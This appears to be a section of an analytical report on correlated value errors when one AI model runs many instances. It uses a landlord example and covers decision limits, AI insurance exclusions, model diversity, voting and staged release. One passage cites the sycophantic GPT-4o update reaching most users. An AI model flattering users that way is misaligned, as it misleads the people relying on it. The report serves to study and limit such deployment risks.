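Risk neutrality suits some decision-makers better than others. A government that faces thousands of small, unrelated risks can let good and bad outcomes offset each other, while one bad year could bankrupt a landlord. The government loses this advantage if the same AI model runs a large part of the economy, because the risks are then large and related.

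A risk-neutral evaluator still counts rare disasters, multiplying their harm by their probability. For shared value errors, that probability is usually little better than a guess. In the population with one rare shared fault, total failures contribute about one unit a year to the expected harm, but they contribute about ten if the fault is ten times as likely as the assessor thinks. A risk-neutral evaluator can therefore have good reason to limit the worst cases, as a precaution against errors in the assessment.

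### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to treat human extinction separately in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the reverse.

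This looks wrong if only deaths count, because in a world of eight billion people the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one kills 80 million more. But the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, whereas extinction would end a civilisation that is only a few thousand years old and might last vastly longer. Parfit noted that people could accept this conclusion for different reasons, some mourning the lost happiness and others the lost science, art and moral progress. The argument has less force for someone who sees no loss in future people never existing.

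Parfit argues that the last 1% of deaths would bring a further loss. A risk-neutral evaluator can include that loss in the expected harm, so the argument does not depend on catastrophe aversion. It applies only where recovery becomes impossible, as it might in Christiano's correlated automation failure. Other large failures get no extra weight from it, so going from 990 cold flats to 1,000 counts only as ten more cold flats.

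Including such a loss can make expected harm almost useless as a guide. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing something worth a billion units adds 1,000 units to the expected harm, a hundred times the total in the running example. If the chance is one in a hundred million, it adds only 10 units. No test could tell these probabilities apart, so it makes sense to set a separate limit on the chance of irreversible loss.

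### A rule with three limits

The assessor can combine these considerations by setting limits on expected harm, expected shortfall and the chance of irreversible loss. The landlord rejects any option that exceeds a limit and chooses the most useful of the rest. Bernard and colleagues support this kind of approach. They argue that the usual formulas for social welfare are too inflexible to balance fairness against catastrophe, and that policymakers may have to weigh several criteria separately.

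Suppose the landlord accepts an expected harm of up to 12 units a year, an expected shortfall of up to 150 units in the worst 1% of years, and a 0.01% yearly chance of irreversible loss, which comes to about 1% in a century. Suppose also that a loss is irreversible if more than 500 instances err at once. If all of a year's errors happen together, the four populations compare as follows:

| | Expected harm (limit 12) | Expected shortfall, worst 1% (limit 150) | Chance of irreversible loss (limit 0.01%) | Result |
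|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 19 | Practically zero | Passes |
| One shared fault | 10 | 117 | 0.1% | Fails on irreversible loss |
| Beta-distributed rate | 10 | 230 | 0.005% | Fails on shortfall |
| All or none | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | Fails on both |

The limit on expected harm matters in other cases. Independent instances with a 2% error rate would pass the other two tests but cause 20 units of harm a year.

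Each limit needs its own justification. The landlord might set the expected-harm limit according to how many requests human staff would mishandle, and the shortfall limit according to how much harm the landlord could repair or pay for in one year. Even a risk-neutral landlord needs the shortfall limit if a larger loss would mean bankruptcy. But if the harm figures already include the cost of bankruptcy, tightening the limit for that reason would count that cost twice. The tenants should have a say in the limit on irreversible loss because they would bear much of that loss.

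The cap is the hardest limit to verify. By the 3/N rule, it would take about 30,000 years without a failure to show from experience alone that a yearly chance is below 0.01%, so the assessor has to rely on the system's design. If the software gives the AI no way to cut off a gas supply or end a tenancy, the AI cannot do either directly, whatever its values. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion in their model of AI attackers and defenders. In that model, removing a dangerous ability altogether protects against attackers of any skill, while detection has to keep improving as the attackers do.

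### How insurers treat correlated AI losses

Insurers have a strong financial reason to avoid concentrated losses. An insurer that covers 1,000 independent instances expects ten units of claims a year and needs about 22 units to pay for a very bad year. The all-or-none population has the same expected claims, but the insurer needs 1,000 units to cover it. If holding capital costs 8% a year and premiums count towards the reserve, the insurer must charge about 11 units a year for the independent instances and about 83 for the all-or-none population.

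The difference comes mostly from the cost of keeping money in reserve, and a government that can borrow after a disaster does not need to hold so much. The difference does not measure how much worse a concentrated loss is for the victims, so an assessor should not use insurance prices to decide how much extra weight disasters deserve.

Many insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage altogether. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes standard wording that lets insurers exclude even bodily injury and property damage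 caused by generative AI. The exclusions do not distinguish between value errors and factual ones.

Specialist insurance for AI risks exists, but the amounts are small. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. By comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

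Correlated failures are one of the main obstacles to insuring AI. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Zurich's *How to navigate a safe AI transformation* lists correlated failures across similar AI systems among the hardest risks to measure. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a study by Martin Eling, which finds that insurers could cover operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, but that failures across many organisations at once are much harder to insure. The study recommends narrow cover, conservative limits and prices based on scenarios. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* that losses may spread even between clients of different providers,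 so customers cannot easily escape the problem by switching.

CSIS also assesses AI against nine standard criteria for insurability. It gives two inconsistent lists of the criteria AI fails, but both include maximum possible loss and unequal information. These two problems make each other worse, because an insurer that does not know which of its customers run the same model cannot tell whether it has insured many small risks or one large one.

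Exclusions protect insurers without preventing any harm. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for some intellectual property claims. A landlord who pays OpenAI $10,000 a year could therefore recover at most $10,000, however many flats flood. If the landlord is uninsured and goes bankrupt, the tenants may get nothing. Concentration then does extra harm, because a landlord who could have compensated ten flooded tenants cannot compensate a thousand.

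Governments have stepped in before where private insurers could not bear correlated losses. The United States did so for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and Britain created a terrorism reinsurance pool in 1993. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar arrangement for catastrophic AI losses, but notes that the nuclear scheme covers only about a hundred reactors at known sites, all under one regulator. An AI scheme would pay victims, but it would make a shared flaw less likely only if the government made safety measures a condition of cover.

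### One shared model or ten independent ones

Suppose the landlord can run all 1,000 instances on one carefully trained model with a 0.5% error rate, or divide them equally among ten models, each with a 1% error rate. Instances of the same model err together or not at all. The table also shows what happens if a tenth of each model's failures have a cause that makes all ten fail.

| | One shared model | Ten independent models | Ten models, a tenth of failures shared |
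|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of any failure | 0.5% | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 500 | 144 | 226 |
| Chance that all 1,000 err | 0.5% | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.1% |

Ten independent models make some failure about 19 times as likely and double the average harm, which adds 500 units over a century. But they reduce the chance of at least one total failure in that century from 39% to almost nothing.

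A risk-neutral landlord should choose the shared model if the total harm is the sum of the individual harms. The ten models are the better choice if a total failure does more than 1,000 units of harm beyond the errors themselves, for example by bankrupting the landlord. The shared model is again the better choice if any one failure is enough to cause the whole disaster.

The shared model breaks two of the landlord's three limits, those on shortfall and irreversible loss. Its error rate would have to fall to 0.15% to meet the shortfall limit and to 0.01% to meet the limit on irreversible loss. The ten independent models meet all three limits, but if just a tenth of their failures have a common cause, they break the same two.

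If half of their failures have a common cause, the ten models are as likely to all fail together as the shared model is to fail, and they still do twice as much harm on average. The landlord would then pay for diversity and get no protection. This could happen with real models. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* gives a rough estimate of 0.56 for the correlation between leading models' departures from majority moral opinion. Those departures were not necessarily errors, but the correlation is high enough that the landlord should measure the overlap before buying ten models.

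### Hedden and Raghavan's defence of monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan warn against relying on the comparison with farming, where a single crop variety can fail everywhere at once. They mostly discuss hiring, where critics fear that if every firm uses the same algorithm, a candidate rejected by one firm will be rejected by all. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the firms still have the same number of jobs to fill. Once the first firm has hired its favourite, the next firm hires the runner-up, so a shared algorithm may change which candidates are left without a job but not how many.

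This defence does not carry over to value errors, because nothing fixes the total number of errors. One instance that wrongly closes a repair request does not prevent the other 999 from doing the same. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that their argument depends on the total being fixed, as it is in hiring. They contrast hiring with film awards, where every jury could honour the same actor, and leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

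They also argue that competition limits the damage, because a firm that finds new information can hire good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. The incentive to use a different model is weaker for safety, because a landlord who pays for one bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit of a smaller disaster goes to other people. Nagaraj and Lee find that when failures can spread between organisations, each organisation spends too little on prevention, which gives regulators a reason to intervene.

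Their most useful point for the landlord is that one system can include as much diversity as many separate ones, like the averaged estimates that did best in their hiring simulation. The landlord could have all ten models examine each request and close it only if at least six agree. If the models fail independently, the chance that six or more fail in the same year is about one in five billion. If a tenth of their failures have a common cause, the yearly chance of total failure is still 0.1%, but the expected harm falls to about one unit. That is far better than giving each model its own 100 instances, which has the same chance of total failure but an expected harm of ten units.

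Voting is more expensive because each decision needs ten models instead of one. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that combining many sources of judgment may be impractical. Voting also works better for deciding whether to close a request than for a long negotiation with a contractor, where the models may propose ten different replies.

### Limits of engineered diversity

A developer might try to produce different models from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* shows mathematically when this can work. If an error depends on random choices during training, repeating the training can produce some models without it. But if the error comes from a gap in the data, every model may have it.

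Suppose one tenant in 1,000 relies on medical equipment that needs a steady power supply, and the developer collects feedback on 1,000 randomly chosen cases. There is a 37% chance that none of them involves such a tenant. If none does, the feedback gives no evidence that these requests are urgent, and all the models may learn to give them low priority. Dividing the cases among ten models does not help, because if the whole set contains no such case, neither does any part. Collecting 7,000 cases reduces the chance of this gap to about 0.1%. The proof concerns models that sort cases into two classes, but a value model that learns from feedback can have the same kind of gap.

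Another option is to tell the instances to behave differently. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 language models and a group of people. Participants gave simple answers, such as a letter of the alphabet or a city, and one version of the task rewarded them for answering differently from their partner. Two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for two people. The models often explained correctly that they should choose something obscure, but then chose the same obscure answer.

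Pairing different models reduced the agreement, as did making word choice more random or asking a model to list many answers and pick one at random. However, no randomness setting made the models as good as people at differing. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average. The experiment concerned arbitrary choices, which are probably easier to differ on than values. A model loses nothing by picking another city, but if its values favor closing a request, choosing at random means sometimes acting against them.

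### Comparing the remedies

Besides using a better model or several different ones, the landlord could cap each version at, say, 200 of the 1,000 instances. A staged release would start a new version on a few instances and expand it only if no problems appeared. A fallback without AI would let staff take over when the system fails.

The table applies each remedy to the all-or-none population with a 1% chance of failure. The assumptions are illustrative, so the table shows what the assessor needs to measure but does not rank the remedies.

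| Remedy | Assumption | Expected harm | Chance of total failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 | 1% |
| Better single model | Training halves the error rate | 5 | 0.5% |
| Ten models, 100 instances each | A tenth of failures have a common cause | 10 | 0.1% |
| Ten models that vote | A tenth of failures have a common cause | 1 | 0.1% |
| At most 200 instances per version | Half of failures come from flaws in every version | 10 | 0.5% |
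| Staged release | A trial on ten instances exposes 80% of flaws | 2.1 | 0.2% |
| Fallback without AI | In half of bad years, staff take over after 100 errors | 5.5 | 0.5% |

Capping each version's share works only against flaws that the versions do not have in common, and new versions often inherit flaws from old ones. A cap also helps against deliberate attacks. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a widely shared model is an attractive target, because the attacker's reward grows with the number of instances while the effort needed to find a weakness may not.

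Staged release works well against flaws that appear early and get reported. If OpenAI had first released the sycophantic GPT-4o update to 1% of its 500 million weekly users, about five million people would have received it instead of nearly everyone. But a trial that ends in September would miss a flaw that appears only in a harsh winter. Staged release also raises Keeney's fairness problem, because the same tenants may always test the new version. Choosing the trial building by lottery gives every tenant an equal chance of going first and still limits the damage.

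Staff who take over without using AI do not share the model's flaws, but they can only prevent errors that have not yet happened. If all 1,000 instances err in one afternoon, the harm may be done before anyone takes over.

Combining remedies helps less than multiplying their effects suggests. A staged release and a fallback would together reduce the chance of total failure from 1% to 0.1% if they failed independently (1% × 0.2 × 0.5). But a sudden event that nobody foresaw would probably defeat both, because the trial would not include it and the staff would have no time to react. The landlord can limit the harm from such events by capping how fast the whole fleet acts. If all 1,000 instances together can close no more than 50 requests a day without a person's approval, a shared flaw can wrongly close at most 50 on the first day. Tenants would wait longer for some finished jobs to close,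 but the staff would have until the next morning to notice the problem.
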